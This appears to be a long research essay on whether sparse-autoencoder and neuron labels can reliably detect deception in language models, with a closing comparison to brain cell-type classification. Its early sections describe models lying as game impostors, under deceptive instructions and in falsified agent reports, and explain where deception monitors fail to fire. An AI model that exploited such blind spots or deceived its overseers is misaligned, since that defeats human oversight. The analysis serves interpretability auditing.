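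Two features did well: "The assistant should promote and embody honesty", with an AUROC of 0.967, and "Acts of deception and dishonesty", with 0.851. Most of the others were of little use. Four features with labels about honesty, education or humility scored exactly 0.500, as a feature that never fires would. The feature for "Contexts involving deception, lying, or questioning truthfulness" scored 0.182, so it was usually more active for crewmates than for impostors. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest that it responds to the analysis of deception, which is what crewmates do when they look for the impostors. Reversing this feature would give an AUROC of 0.818, the third best of the ten, but an auditor who trusted its label would read it backwards.

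The impostors' prompt tells them that they are impostors, so a feature could score well on this test by detecting the role, even when an impostor's statement is true. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses a newer set of Among Us statements that separates a player's role from whether the statement is false. Role and lying are hard to tell apart in ordinary games because crewmates rarely lie, so all 1,616 false crewmate statements in this set had to come from models with an added instruction to assert a falsehood.

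Steering failed here too. Small adjustments to the best features did not change how impostors played, and larger ones garbled their output. A feature can therefore detect a behaviour well without giving any control over it.

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, also selected features by behaviour instead of by label. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B whether simple statements were true, under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions. On affirmative statements, Llama's accuracy fell from 97% to 10% under the deceptive instruction. Average SAE activations also changed sharply under that instruction, mostly in the early and middle layers, but differed little between the truthful and neutral ones. Several features consistently flipped. But only the deceptive prompt contains the words "dishonest" and "deceptive", so these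 features may respond to the instruction and not to the lie that follows.

### Raw activations and features across types of lie

A fairer comparison gives a classifier the whole dictionary, as *Beyond Liars' Bench* did with 131,072 features. They were about as good as raw activation vectors overall, but the results for separate types of lie show how little that average settles. *Beyond Liars' Bench* trained its classifiers on 1,000 examples from a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations and then tested them on four other kinds of lie. These are the results for logistic regression:

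| Type of lie | AUROC, raw | AUROC, SAE | Recall, raw | Recall, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of something false about the model | 0.67 | 0.67 | 93% | 86% |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 22% | 11% |
| Wrong answers to questions in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 32% | 29% |
| Denying knowledge of a hazardous task | 0.35 | 0.31 | 32% | 13% |

The recall in the first row is high, but together with the AUROC it implies many false alarms. If recall is 93% at a false-alarm rate q, it is at least 93% at every higher rate, so the AUROC must be at least 0.93 × (1 − q). An AUROC of 0.67 therefore means that q is at least 28%. In the last row, the AUROC is below 0.5 for both kinds of input, so the classifiers tend to score honest answers higher than lies.

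The SAE is not the main cause of these failures. When the researchers asked the model whether its last response was deceptive and trained a classifier on examples of the same type of lie, AUROC rose to between 0.61 and 0.92 for both raw vectors and SAE features. The two differed by at most 0.03, so the SAE had kept nearly all the information the classifier needed. The direction that separates lies from honest answers didn't carry over from one type of lie to another, and a single feature labelled "deception" has only one direction.

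### How much an inactive feature should lower suspicion

Suppose an auditor starts with a probability π that an answer is a lie. The feature fires on a share r of lies (its recall) and a share q of honest answers (its false-alarm rate). If it doesn't fire, the probability of a lie becomes

P(lie | inactive) = π(1 − r) / [π(1 − r) + (1 − π)(1 − q)]

With π = 50%, r = 95% and q = 1%, the probability that the model is lying when the feature is silent is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.99), or about 5%. If recall is only 20% and the false-alarm rate is the same, the probability is 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.99), or about 45%, which is only slightly below the 50% the auditor started with.

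The two features look much more alike when they fire, with the probability of a lie rising to 99% for the sensitive feature and 95% for the insensitive one. Labellers usually judge a feature only by the cases in which it fires, so they could easily mistake these two for equally good detectors.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee high recall at a low false-alarm rate. If the scores for lies and for honest answers follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.851, like that of "Acts of deception and dishonesty", corresponds to a recall of about 20% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. At the same false-alarm rate, an AUROC of 0.967 corresponds to a recall of about 61%, and a recall of 95% would require an AUROC of about 0.998.

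Real recall can be lower than these curves suggest. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a linear probe for falsified reports by AI agents, using the activations of one model as it reread the work of another. The probe's AUROC was 0.979. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the bell curves would predict a recall of about 71%, but the probe caught 18.9% of the cases. Allowing 2% raised this to 56.8%. With these figures in the formula, a silent probe lowers a prior of 50% to about 45% at the first rate and 31% at the second. These results are approximate because the study counts false alarms per turn and detections per complete run.

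### Misses that repeat

An auditor might hope to make up for a feature's low recall by checking it on more answers. Suppose a model is equally likely to lie in all of its answers or in none, and a feature with 20% recall and no false positives stays silent for ten answers. If misses are independent, the chance of a lying model producing ten in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The silence therefore lowers the probability that the model is lying from 50% to about 10%, and ten more silent answers lower it to about 1%.

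Absorption breaks this calculation because the misses it causes are not independent. Suppose the feature fires on every lie of some kinds, which make up 20% of lies, and never on the remaining 80%, because more specific features have absorbed them. Its overall recall is still 20%. But if the model tells the same kind of lie ten times, the feature fires either every time or never. The chance that it never fires is 80%, the same as for a single answer. After ten answers on which the feature stays silent, the probability that the model is lying is about 47%. This is slightly higher than after one answer, because an honest model would have had a 10% chance of setting off a false alarm by then.

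Adding more text of the same sort or rewording the same question therefore doesn't help. The auditor needs known lies of different kinds, such as bluffs, omissions and false denials, and needs to measure recall separately for each. The table above suggests how much recall can differ between kinds. A feature that fires on nine bluffs in ten may still miss most false denials, and averaging the two recalls would hide the difference.

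### What measured sensitivity covers

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* estimated recall for thousands of features. For each feature, a language model wrote ten new passages similar to 15 that activate the feature, without seeing its label. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. Human raters compared new passages that had failed to activate a feature with the originals, to check that the misses were real. They judged 79% of these passages indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of real activating passages.

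Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in *Gemma Scope* dictionaries with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with about a million. It was higher in dictionaries that allowed more features to be active at once. We would expect both trends from absorption, although the study didn't trace the misses to a cause. Sensitivity also fell with width in Matryoshka SAEs, despite their low absorption on first letters. In one dictionary with a million features, 1,347 of the features tested had label scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, including 23 that fired on at most a fifth.

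These averages probably make the dictionaries look better than they are, because the method excludes features that fire too rarely to supply 15 passages in 2 million tokens or that stop firing when the passage is shortened. In the widest dictionaries, this excluded 79% of features. A feature for a rare kind of deception, or one that needs a long conversation to tell a lie from the truth, would probably be excluded.

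An auditor also can't use a sensitivity of 0.93 as r in the formula. Sensitivity measures how reliably a feature fires on text like its own examples, while r measures how reliably it fires on the concept in the label. A "deception" feature whose examples all come from crime novels could fire on every new passage about a swindler and on none of the model's own lies. It would then have perfect sensitivity but zero recall for lies. Measuring r requires a set of lies collected independently of the feature, which *The Secret Agenda* tried to assemble.

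### From a deception label to reports of experience

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, use features labelled "deception" to study whether a model's statements about itself are sincere. They first prompted models, without mentioning consciousness, to focus on their own focusing and keep feeding the output back into the input. Seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then reported subjective experience in 66% to 100% of trials. After control prompts, six of them almost never did, but Claude 4 Opus often did.

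Berg and colleagues ran their steering experiment on Llama 3.3 70B with Goodfire's SAE. Two of the features they steered share their labels with features in the studies above, "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" and "Acts of deception and dishonesty", and others concern roleplay. After the self-referential prompt, they suppressed or amplified two to four of these features together and asked, "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?" The answer was yes in 96% of trials with the features suppressed and in 16% with them amplified.

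Berg and colleagues reason that if a model's claims of experience were a performance, strengthening its features for deception and roleplay should make the claims more common. Strengthening them made the claims less common, so the model may be roleplaying when it denies experience. They don't conclude that current models are conscious.

The effect of steering on the answers doesn't depend on any label, but the conclusion about sincerity does, because it assumes that suppressing these features makes the model more honest. The surprising result suggests that the denials are insincere if the labels are right, but it would not be surprising if the labels misdescribed what the directions do. Another of the features has a label about roleplay that conceals an artificial nature. Taken literally, this label implies that amplifying the feature will make the model hide that it is a machine, but the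 amplified model typically insisted that it was one.

Berg and colleagues ran three controls on the steering:

- They applied the same steering to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Answers were truthful 44% of the time with the features suppressed and 20% with them amplified, and the difference had the same sign in 28 of 29 categories.
- They repeated the steering after the control prompts. The model reported no experience in either condition, so suppression alone does not produce the claims.
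- They steered the model on violent, sexual, political and other content that safety training discourages. Its behaviour hardly changed, which is evidence against a general weakening of that training.

All three controls keep the same features and change the questions. TruthfulQA comes closest to testing the labels, and its result favours them, but a false answer there may be an ordinary mistake. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found that probes trained on instructed dishonesty failed on TruthfulQA when the model had no such instructions, and they suggest that the model isn't trying to deceive when it processes those wrong answers. The reported gap also compares suppressing the features with amplifying them, so much of it could come from amplification making the answers worse.

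The second control is hard to interpret. If suppression stops the model from acting out its denials, we might expect fewer denials after the control prompts too. Berg and colleagues can reply that the experience exists only in the self-referential state, but the steering doesn't test that assumption. In both of the other steering studies, the model kept lying when researchers adjusted features labelled as honesty or deception, which also counts against the labels. These results don't directly refute Berg and colleagues, because the game gave the model a reason to lie and the settings differed.

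Training is another possible explanation. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) compares 115 models and attributes their denials of consciousness to training by AI companies. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that a model claiming experience may be drawing on human descriptions of inner life without representing this as roleplay, in which case deception features would have nothing to detect. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) argues that models do this. If so, neither the claims nor the denials would be reports about the model's state, and steering would only make one learned response more likely than the other. Berg and colleagues say that separating these possibilities will require models that haven't been trained to deny consciousness.

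*No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that suppressing the features may change what the model believes, leading it to represent "I am sentient" as true, rather than reveal a belief it already had. The paper suggests testing this by combining the steering with probes that estimate which statements the model treats as true. If suppression changes both the probe's result and the model's answer, it has altered the belief. If the probe indicates a belief in sentience both before and after suppression, and only the answer changes, the original denial was insincere, whatever label the feature has.

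## Labelling neurons instead of dictionary features

The neurons in a language model's MLP layers are part of the model itself, unlike SAE features. They stay the same whatever width, sparsity or seed someone chooses for an SAE, so a neuron's label always refers to the same unit.

Researchers turned away from neurons because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, and a 2023 comparison by Bricken and colleagues favoured features. That year, GPT-4 wrote short explanations for about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. Only 5,203 of the explanations (1.7%) accounted for more than half of the variance in their neuron's activations, according to the essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project behind that figure and now works at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the results are very different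 with better tools and newer models.

### How a neuron differs from an arbitrary direction

In recent models such as Llama and Qwen, each MLP neuron multiplies two scores that it computes from the layer's input vector x:

h_i = SiLU(g_i · x) × (u_i · x)

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, so the first factor acts as a gate and stays small unless g_i · x is positive. The second factor can have either sign. A neuron can therefore fire positively or negatively, and researchers often label these two poles separately. The layer then adds this sum to the residual stream:

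Σ h_i w_i

Each w_i is a fixed vector that plays the same role as a feature's decoder direction. Unlike an SAE's reconstruction, the sum equals the MLP's output exactly.

The architecture singles out neurons because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. Suppose two ReLU neurons have scores of 1 and −1. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair counterclockwise by 45°, then apply ReLU and rotate back, we get (1, −1) instead. The residual stream has no such nonlinearity. We could rotate it and adjust the surrounding weights without changing what the model computes, so there is no special reason to label its individual entries.

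### Small circuits in Llama 3.1

At the research organisation Transluce, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured how many neurons a model needs for one task. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentence openings such as "The athlete that the managers" and recorded how strongly it preferred the correct verb form ("like") to the wrong one ("likes"). Then they let only a chosen set of neurons work normally and fixed all the others at their average activation. The set's faithfulness is

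faithfulness = (m_set − m_none) / (m_all − m_none)

where m is the model's preference for the correct verb when the chosen set, none or all of the neurons work normally. About 200 neurons were enough to bring faithfulness close to 1, and disabling only those neurons removed nearly all of the preference. Circuits built from SAE features needed a similar number of units.

Earlier comparisons were less favourable to neurons, partly because they used the entries of the MLP's output vector, which are sums of the neurons' contributions. Circuits built from those entries were about 100 times as large. Arora and colleagues closed the rest of the gap by switching to a better method of estimating each neuron's effect.

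A small circuit doesn't show that each of its neurons has only one function, since all 200 could do something unrelated in other sentences. In a second experiment, which bears more directly on labels, the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 influential neurons for this question and hand-picked 23 whose automatic labels seemed especially meaningful. The 23 fell into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital", which matched the groups Anthropic researchers had found in a different model using learned features. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. One neuron, labelled as responding to "is" in statements about state capitals, could by itself switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions.

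This is good evidence that some labels still apply when both the model and the unit change. But the researchers already knew Anthropic's groups when they chose 9% of the neurons, and adjusting the group for "state" did not change the model's top answer. Some labels also fit their group loosely. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group has the label "words ending in 'un'".

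### Estimates of how many neurons have one job

From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, Cammarata puts the share of poles with a single main job at about 90%, although many of these also have minor offshoots, which are related to the main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata says the offshoots grow during training, as when a neuron for "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

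Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how far down the activation range one looks and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic fires weakly on stories of other voyages and on steam engines. These topics are related enough to count as one thing, but an auditor who took the label literally would be wrong about those passages. The weak activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature pose a similar problem.

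In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) proposed a measure that relies less on how similar the texts seem to a reader. They traced which parts of the model cause a neuron to fire and which parts use its output, then grouped similar patterns into "modes". Two texts on different topics can belong to the same mode if the model processes them in the same way. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had only one mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, but some had several unrelated roles.

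Tigges and colleagues also tested written descriptions of the neurons. Given a description, a language model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is easier than finding the activating passages in ordinary text. If the model misclassified 5% of each kind of passage and the neuron fired in one passage out of 100, only about 16% of the passages it picked out would activate the neuron. In a harder test, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the real values with the simulated ones undid 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off.

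Weak activations mattered little to the predictions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%.

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) tested how far this last result generalises by allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. So even if every neuron had a perfect label, a full account of one prediction would involve more labels than anyone could read. The Goodfire test had also left out an expert that processes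 every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the share of active neurons kept under Goodfire's rule rose from 7.8% to about 18%.

The router may make neurons look more selective than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons fired on few distinct tokens partly because the router sent them only certain kinds of token. inneratom-ai had not yet checked for this effect in Goodfire's model, where routing depends less on the token, or tested the 90% estimate.

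In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) questions the choice of text and asks for tests on jailbreaks, system prompts, gibberish and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. An auditor has reason to share this concern, because a neuron that plays one role on ordinary text could play another on the inputs that matter for safety.

### One output for two topics

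Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to output "John". Its automatic label, which describes only when the neuron fires, doesn't include the name.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) use this example to argue for judging neurons by what they add to the residual stream, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They translated neurons' output vectors into words with the J-lens, a tool that uses gradients averaged over many tokens. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to other layers across most of the model.

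The 1% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. Shone and Dunlap count how often a neuron's output mixes concepts, while Cammarata counts poles and asks what each one detects. A neuron that fires on many topics but always promotes the same word could therefore count as single-concept by Shone and Dunlap's measure but not by Cammarata's.

### What the labeller still decides

Labels on neurons don't depend on an SAE's settings, but two careful labellers can still disagree about the same neuron. One might call neuron 2760 "John", and the other might list the topics it fires on. They can also choose different cut-offs for weak activations, or look at different texts.

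A neuron's labels can also depend on the tool used to produce them. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved J-lens that fits a separate average to each cluster of activations, largely ignores clusters with poor readouts and filters out spurious words. Switching between the original and improved lenses could change the words attached to an unchanged neuron. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses language-model agents to divide a neuron's activating text into clusters, such as "contextual causation" and "prepositional usage", and labels each cluster separately. The number of labels therefore depends partly on how finely the clustering algorithm divides the text.

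Researchers can also divide the neuron itself. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) do this with ROTATE, which works on a neuron's weights and needs no text. It searches for directions that score very high on a few words in the model's vocabulary and low on the rest. They call these directions vocabulary channels and recovered them in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. If one neuron contains several channels, a single label for it may cover a mixture, as "Einstein" did for an SAE feature. The channels also depend on an optimization objective that researchers chose, so using them instead of whole neurons gives up part of the advantage of fixed units.

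### Concepts spread over many neurons

An auditor usually starts with a concept and wants to find where the model represents it. Neurons are less helpful for this because many of them may contribute to one concept. Suppose 100 neurons each add a vector of length 1, all at right angles to one another, and the concept corresponds to their sum. The sum has length 10, and each neuron's vector has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with it. Switching off one neuron reduces the length to √99, or about 9.95, so testing neurons one at a time would suggest that none of them matters.

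Shone and Dunlap found something similar for facts. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. The auditor therefore has to label a group of neurons, and someone has to decide which neurons belong to it. Arora and colleagues say that the field still lacks a principled way to group neurons in a circuit.

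Detecting harmful text is a practical test of whether a few well-chosen neurons are enough. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So labelled neurons are a reasonable starting point when an auditor has no labelled examples.

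### The residual stream and separately trained models

Neuron labels cover only what the MLP layers compute. Attention layers also write to the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons, partly because the residual stream needs more compression and partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If so, neurons could replace dictionaries for MLP layers, but there would be no ready-made substitute for the residual-stream SAEs used in most of the experiments above.

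Others still doubt that neurons are good units, even within MLP layers. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) argues that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on context. It adds that clean units would not be enough to understand a model from its weights. Two units can have a strong connection through the residual stream even if they are never active together, so someone reading their labels and weights would infer a link that the model doesn't use.

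Neuron labels are most stable when one model derives from another. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights but keeps the same neurons, so Shone and Dunlap could compare each neuron in a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the original. They found that fine-tuning reused functions learned in earlier training, and the comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

No such correspondence exists between models trained from different random starts. Reordering the neurons in an MLP layer, along with their weights, leaves the layer's output unchanged, so neuron 2760 in one model has no connection with neuron 2760 in another. Researchers must match neurons by their behaviour, as they do SAE features, and in the small models of Bricken and colleagues the neurons matched less well than the features. Models may still combine concepts in somewhat regular ways. *Signal in the Noise* (2025) reports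 that patterns of interference between concepts carry over between models of different sizes and families, although these patterns match human intuition only weakly.

Neurons can also become more specific as a model grows. Cammarata trained versions of an image-recognition network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific kinds. This resembles feature splitting, except that the number of units depends on the model being studied rather than on the size of a dictionary.

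## Lumping and splitting in the classification of brain cells

Neuroscientists have argued for more than a century about how many kinds of cell a brain contains. Biologists call people who prefer a few broad categories lumpers and people who prefer many narrow ones splitters. Measurements of gene activity in single cells have recently given both sides far more data, and the finest classifications now have thousands of groups. As with SAE features, the number of groups depends partly on settings that researchers choose, but neuroscientists have had longer to work out which divisions to keep.

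### From gene counts to clusters

Nearly all the cells in a brain carry the same genes, but they use different ones. A cell makes RNA copies of the genes it uses, and single-cell RNA sequencing counts these copies for thousands of genes at once. The resulting list of counts is called the cell's transcriptome.

In *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023) classified about 4 million cells from mouse brains in this way. Their software compressed the lists, linked cells with similar lists into a network, and divided the network into groups with the Leiden algorithm, which looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them. The software then repeated the process within each group until it found no further groups.

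The Leiden algorithm has a resolution setting, γ. In a common version, merging groups A and B improves the result only if

L_AB > γ k_A k_B / (2m)

Here L_AB is the number of links between the two groups, k_A and k_B are the numbers of link ends in each group, and m is the number of links in the whole network. With γ = 1, the right-hand side is the number of links we would expect between the groups by chance. If k_A and k_B are both 100 and m is 1,000, we would expect 5. If the groups actually have 20 links between them, the same cells form one group when γ is below 4 and two when it is above 4.

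Yao and colleagues kept two clusters separate only if enough genes distinguished them. In the newer of their two main datasets, a gene counted only if it was active in at least half the cells in one cluster, its activity differed more than twofold between the clusters, and it was active in a much smaller share of cells in the other cluster. For example, if it was active in 60% of the cells in one cluster, it had to be active in fewer than 18% in the other. Each gene added at most 20 points to a score that had to reach 150, so a split needed at least eight genes. The team later lowered the required score to 80 for some hindbrain neurons and a class that includes astrocytes (a kind of support cell), because the first clusters there had mixed dissimilar cells or missed patterns visible in a separate map of where cells lie in the brain.

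### Five thousand types, or thirty-four

The finished mouse atlas has four nested levels: 34 classes, 338 subclasses, 1,201 supertypes and 5,322 clusters. To build the upper levels, Yao and colleagues clustered the clusters. Clustering at a resolution of 0.2 gave 48 groups, the first draft of the classes, and a resolution of 8 gave 240, the first draft of the subclasses. The team then split and merged groups by hand.

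They also chose the genes for this step, trying all 8,460 marker genes and then only the 534 that code for transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. They kept the second version because it better matched what biologists already knew about the cells' locations and lineages. The match between the upper levels and earlier anatomical work therefore partly results from that choice.

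The broader groups are also easier to recognize. A classifier trained on four fifths of the cells and tested on the rest had a median accuracy of 98% for subclasses and 87% for clusters. Yao and colleagues warn that some clusters may not be true cell types.

The Allen Institute's *Whole Human Brain Taxonomy* lists 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters, based on more than three million cell nuclei from three donors. The team, led by Kimberly Siletti and Sten Linnarsson, considered the subclusters more detailed but less robust. It also grouped the clusters into 31 superclusters, including one with neurons from most regions of the brain that it named "splatter" after its appearance on a two-dimensional plot.

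News reports described these levels differently. Axios' *New brain map reveals thousands of cell types* (2023) reported more than 3,300 "cell types", while Scientific American described 461 broad categories with more than 3,000 subtypes. The two teams used different methods and stopping rules, so the totals do not show that mice have more types of brain cell than people. The review *Advances in the Comprehensive Tree Shrew Brain Atlas* lists another atlas of the whole mouse brain with only 308 clusters.

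Cell-type counts have also changed quickly within a single brain region. The number of excitatory cell types reported in the mouse visual cortex rose from 19 in 2016 to 33 in 2018, according to *Identity crisis* (Yang, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026).

### Several measurements of the same cell

In a 2022 review, Hongkui Zeng of the Allen Institute, a senior member of the mouse atlas team, points out that researchers could in theory subdivide clusters forever, and that measuring more cells produces more clusters. A useful level of detail must therefore also reflect the cells' other properties, such as shape, electrical behaviour, connections and function.

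Patch-seq measures several of these in the same cell. A researcher attaches a fine glass pipette to a living neuron, records how it fires, and draws out its contents for RNA sequencing. Filling the cell with dye also reveals its shape. Zeng describes two such studies of the mouse cortex. In the motor cortex, Scala and colleagues found that subclasses differed clearly in gene activity, shape and electrical behaviour. Within a subclass, these properties mostly varied gradually, and some of the finest types contained cells that behaved differently.

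Gouwens and colleagues defined new types of inhibitory neurons in the visual cortex at the level where the three kinds of measurement agreed. These types are broader than the finest gene-expression clusters but narrower than the subclasses. Researchers can predict one kind of property from another at this level, which is a good reason to keep these splits.

Other measurements support different levels of classification. According to Zeng, inhibitory types in the visual cortex differ in how they respond when a mouse runs or rests, but responses to visual features such as orientation differ only between subclasses. Among excitatory neurons, the long fibres that carry signals to other regions vary a lot within a subclass, and this variation does not readily match the gene-expression types, possibly because the connections form early in development and leave little trace in the adult cell's gene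 activity.

### Retinal ganglion cells

Agreement is best in the retina. Retinal ganglion cells carry all visual signals from the eye to the brain. Researchers can shine patterns of light on an isolated retina and record each cell's response. *Unified classification of mouse retinal ganglion cells* (2022) sorted 1,859 cells into 42 types by these responses, and added data on shape or gene expression for some. A gene-expression atlas that *ProtoCloud* uses as a test case has 45 types.

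Similar totals are weak evidence by themselves, since two classifications could both have about 40 groups but divide the cells differently. Measuring several properties of the same cells is a better test. The retina also allows a spatial test that isn't possible in most brain regions. Ganglion cells of one type tend to be evenly spaced and together cover the visual field. A group that wrongly combines two types will therefore have some cells too close together, while a group that contains only part of a type will have gaps.

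Bipolar cells, which pass signals from the light receptors to the ganglion cells, give an even clearer result. *Cell ontology in an age of data-driven cell classification* describes how Shekhar and colleagues clustered 25,000 of them by gene activity and found 15 types. They used marker genes to find cells of each type under the microscope. The types reproduced the classical ones and subdivided some of them. *A community-based transcriptomics classification and nomenclature of neocortical cell types* (Yuste, Hawrylycz and colleagues, 2020) reports essentially perfect agreement between these types and those found by electron microscopy and by recording the cells' activity.

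### Gradients in the cortex and striatum

Many neurons in the cortex have no such clear boundaries. In one large group of excitatory neurons, gene activity changes gradually from the upper layers to the lower ones. Cells at the two ends are plainly different, but there is no obvious place to divide them. Zeng reports similar gradients among the main neurons of the striatum, a region involved in movement and motivation.

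A simple calculation shows why more data cannot settle the number of types on a gradient. Suppose that the average activity of a gene rises by g per unit of distance, that individual cells vary around this average with standard deviation σ, and that the sample contains N cells per unit of distance. Two neighbouring segments of width w each contain Nw cells, and their averages differ by gw. Measured in standard errors, the difference is

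z = (g w / σ) √(N w / 2)

If a split only requires z to reach a fixed minimum, the narrowest segments that pass have a width proportional to 1/N^(1/3), so a researcher with a thousand times as many cells could find ten times as many "types" on the same gradient. The mouse atlas's rule prevents this by also requiring a twofold difference in gene activity, because neighbouring segments become more alike as they get narrower and eventually fail that test. But the number of clusters then depends on the choice of twofold as the threshold.

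The gradient is real. Zeng describes a study that mapped gene activity in slices of mouse motor cortex and found that the types fell in the same order by gene activity as by depth. A cell's position along the gradient is therefore informative even if the boundaries between types are arbitrary.

Sparta, Hamilton and colleagues (2023) are more sceptical in *A lack of distinct cell identities in single-cell measurements*. Across several tissues, species and measurement methods, they found that cells of different types occupy the same regions of the space of possible measurements, which challenges the common idea that each type has its own region. Their finding does not fit easily with the retinal results, where independent measurements recover the same types.

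Clusters can also reflect a temporary state, such as stress or recent activity, rather than a lasting type. To test how much of a neuron's identity survives outside the brain, Yang and colleagues grew neurons from newborn mice in dishes for two weeks and used eight automatic methods to match them to types from intact cortex. All the major subclasses were still recognizable, but the methods agreed less often on finer types, and one group of cells could not be confidently matched to any known subclass. The cultured cells yielded lower-quality data, which may explain some of the disagreement.

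### Proposals for a common system

In 2005, researchers met in Petilla, Spain, to standardize the description of inhibitory neurons in the cortex. They agreed on terms but not on a classification. In 2017, Zeng and Sanes proposed a hierarchy of classes, subclasses and types, which *Electrophysiological and Transcriptomic Features Reveal a Circular Taxonomy of Cortical Neurons* summarizes. A hierarchy shows how types are related and is easier to update. It also lets researchers agree on a subclass while they still disagree about the types within it.

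Yuste and colleagues, a group of more than 70 researchers, built on this idea in 2020 by proposing a classification based on gene expression, with other measurements added as they become available. In their system, lumping and splitting correspond to different levels of one tree. Types would be probabilistic, so a cell between two types might have a 60% chance of belonging to one and a 40% chance of belonging to the other. They recommend validating each cluster by checking that different statistical methods find it and that other kinds of data support it.

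Yuste and colleagues also wanted names to be easier to track. Every cluster would get a permanent accession number, but only robust and reproducible ones would get an official name. An expert committee would oversee revised versions of the classification, as geneticists have done with the human genome. They quote a Basque proverb, "that which has a name exists", to stress the importance of names. But a name can also make a cluster seem more real than the evidence justifies.

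Later work adopted parts of this plan. The human taxonomy has a version number and an accession number, and the mouse atlas added a fourth level, supertypes. But Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a tree cannot capture all the relations between cell types. Zeng's review gives more weight to evolution and development, treating a type as a lineage whose identity is encoded in the genome. It proposes that some connections and functions should not define types because they arise from experience or interactions with other cells.

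### Craver on where a mechanism ends

Deciding which properties define a type is partly a philosophical problem. The philosopher Richard Boyd holds that many natural kinds, the categories that science discovers, are homeostatic property clusters, which are sets of properties that tend to occur together, usually because some mechanism keeps them together. Researchers then seem able to settle disputes between lumpers and splitters by looking at mechanisms. They should split a category that depends on two mechanisms and combine categories that depend on the same one. In a standard example, researchers split memory into several kinds after studies of patients such as Henry Molaison showed that conscious recall depends on different brain structures from other forms of memory.

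Carl Craver argues in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009) that mechanisms alone cannot settle disputes over lumping and splitting. He argues that convention unavoidably helps decide which mechanisms define kinds, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins. In his view, that boundary depends partly on what we want to explain.

According to a talk abstract on the site World Wide, a retinal ganglion cell called "Bursty Suppressed-by-Contrast" functions differently from another well-known ganglion cell because of its own electrical properties, not its inputs from other cells. Someone explaining how the retina delivers signals to ganglion cells could stop at those inputs and group the two cells together, but someone explaining which signals reach the brain would have to include the cells' own properties and would therefore separate them.

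According to *The Distinction between Psychological Kinds and Natural Kinds Revisited*, Boyd judges a kind by whether it supports inductive generalization, and does not require it to be independent of human minds. On this view, a category with a partly conventional boundary can still be natural if what we learn from some members holds for others. The 15 types of bipolar cell pass this test easily, since a cell's gene activity predicts its shape. But the test doesn't select a single level of classification, because broad classes and narrow types both support generalizations, but about different properties.

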